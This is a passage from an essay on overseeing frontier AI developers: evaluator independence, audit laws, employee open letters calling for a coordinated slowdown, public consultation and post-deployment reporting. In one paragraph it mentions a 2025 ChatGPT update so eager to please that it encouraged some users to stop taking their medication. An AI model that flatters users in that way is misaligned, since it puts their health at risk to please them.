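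Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners. But he argues that access to selected materials falls short of the "employee-level access" Altman promised, and he compares Goodfire's part to contract work. "Employee-level access" had no agreed definition, so OpenAI could decide for itself what would count as keeping the promise.

Money can also affect an evaluator's independence, because an evaluator that fears losing a large client has a reason to soften its report, even if nobody asks it to. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going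 rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

### From promises to legal duties

An evaluator can publish a warning but can't make a company act on it. A legislature can attach penalties to an audit, and a company can't withdraw from a legal duty when its plans change. Illinois has enacted a law requiring audits of frontier developers. The effect of any such law depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, whether the state receives the unredacted report, and what happens after a bad result. If the developer controls all three, a compulsory audit may reveal no more than a voluntary one.

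| Case | Who sets the standard? | Who sees the evidence? | Who can impose a consequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's notice to Australia, September 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI first, then the agency it told | The government, if it finds that the breach was illegal; a reporting law is still under discussion |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, dropped in February 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic and anyone it invites | Only Anthropic |
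| Embedded evaluators, promised in September 2026 | The company, in talks with each evaluator | The evaluator; the public sees what remains after redaction | Nobody directly; evaluators can publish and object |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The companies and the White House | Auditors or evaluators working with the companies | Nobody, because the accord is voluntary |
| Audit duty in Illinois | The state legislature | The auditor, and others if the law allows | The state, as far as the law allows |

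State laws may still be too weak for the problem their sponsors want to solve. A single state can make a developer accept an audit, but it can't negotiate with China or make every company in the world slow down together. On 4 September the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI, who had already won binding rules, asked developers to work together voluntarily until safety research catches up. Their statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), said coordinated efforts to control the pace of development are "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe.

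### Employees who disagree

A company has one official position, but its thousands of employees have different opinions. They are citizens too, and some know about dangers that their employer hasn't disclosed. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI development might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

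The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signatories. He said they did not want a pause but were worried about how the technology was advancing. They wanted government help because no company can safely slow down alone, as in the race Landemore and Tang describe.

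The statement soon had 1,224 signatories, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count of signatures from the first evening, which used LinkedIn's figures for the size of each company's workforce.

| Company | Share of workforce that signed | Signatures | Workforce (rounded) |
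|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

These shares don't measure what employees think. Some who didn't sign may have disagreed, but others may not have heard about the statement or may have had nothing to do with research. Mowshowitz notes that the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. The signatories also share many sources, so a thousand signatures are much weaker evidence about the danger than a thousand independent judgements.

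The statement is still useful evidence that people close to the work take rapid acceleration seriously. A warning from someone who profits from AI usually deserves more weight than a reassurance. But a rule that slowed every developer could also protect the leaders from newer rivals, so signing wasn't necessarily against a leading company's interests.

It is also hard to separate employees' views from their company's when its chief executive signs. A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, although some of their own bosses had also signed. They may have feared their employers, online abuse or something else.

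Those who commented publicly disagreed about how far to go. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down if humanity is to survive. Geoff Penington, another colleague, pointed out that coordination could raise problems under antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, agreed with the company's stated view that democratic processes should settle the pace of AI development. He added that the public and policymakers can't make such decisions without the necessary information.

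Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thought the statement much too mild. He wrote that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20% or over 90%, and that if engineers disagreed in that way about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. The mild wording probably widened support, but it also makes it hard to tell from a signature how much risk the signatory would accept.

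So far, the main actors have mostly asked one another to act first. Employees asked the federal government for help, and state legislators asked the companies. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### Protecting employees as witnesses

Employees have also spoken out without their companies' support. In an earlier letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable while governments did not. The Hill reported that they complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the company. Six of the 13 signed anonymously.

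Employees of rival companies also learn from joint letters where the others stand. Staff at Google and OpenAI used one to urge limits on military AI, and said government officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). In Landemore and Tang's stag hunt, such assurance makes cooperation more likely. Assurance from employees works only if they can influence what their companies do.

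The terms of evaluators' interviews with employees affect how much employees can reveal. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over which of its employees' warnings the public hears. Apollo may still say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

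A regulator could interview an AI developer's employees without their managers present, check their claims against documents and punish a company that retaliated against them. Employees would then be expert witnesses whose interests the regulator knew about. They would also have the same chance as anyone else of being chosen for a citizens' assembly. An employee could reasonably serve in an assembly on AI in schools, for example, but should step aside if the assembly was judging her employer's model.

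### When companies consult the public

Developers have also asked the public how their models should behave. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles online, then trained an experimental model on the result. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave grants to ten outside teams to test ways of consulting the public. Developers can learn what people want from a model more directly this way than by having their own staff guess.

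Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, calls such efforts useful building blocks but doubts that they amount to democratic oversight. In the organisation's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, she objects that the companies set the agenda and don't have to follow the results. She also criticises some consultations for being held only online, using narrow samples or excluding people who know nothing about AI. Those people can still be harmed, as a hospital patient could be by an attack, even if excluding them makes the discussion easier.

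Control of the agenda is the most serious of these limits, because better sampling can't fix it. Suppose 60% of the public would prefer the developer in the release case to wait six months. The developer instead asks a representative group whether the model should refuse suspicious requests politely or bluntly, and 80% say politely. It can truthfully announce that it followed the wishes of a large majority, even though the group had no chance to discuss the delay that most of the public wants. The Brussels jurors had a similar problem when their facilitators discouraged them from asking whether AI should allocate electricity at all.

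Public complaints sometimes change a model even when the developer hasn't asked for input. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so eager to please that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. After about a week of complaints on social media, OpenAI withdrew the update. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* to argue for a permanent system for people to report problems with AI. Many similar reports can reveal a fault that the company's tests missed, even though one report alone may mean little. Social media works poorly for this because it favours problems that are funny or shocking over those that quietly affect a small group.

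Such a reporting system needs an administrator to decide what people can report, how to combine the reports and what pattern should trigger action. Dai and colleagues consider three candidates: the developer, an organisation that uses the product (such as a hospital) or an outside body (such as a government agency). US health agencies already run a similar system for vaccines, in which an unusual number of reports about one side effect can lead to an investigation.

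A developer could respond fastest, but it would control the evidence about its own product. An outside administrator could compare companies and publish results the companies disliked. Neither would hear much from people who didn't know a model was involved. When a cyberattack closes a hospital, for example, patients usually can't tell whether an AI system helped the attackers.

A company can reasonably use its own consultation to make its own choices, such as how polite its assistant should be. But it can't obtain the consent of the patients in the release case by consulting other people about a question it picked.
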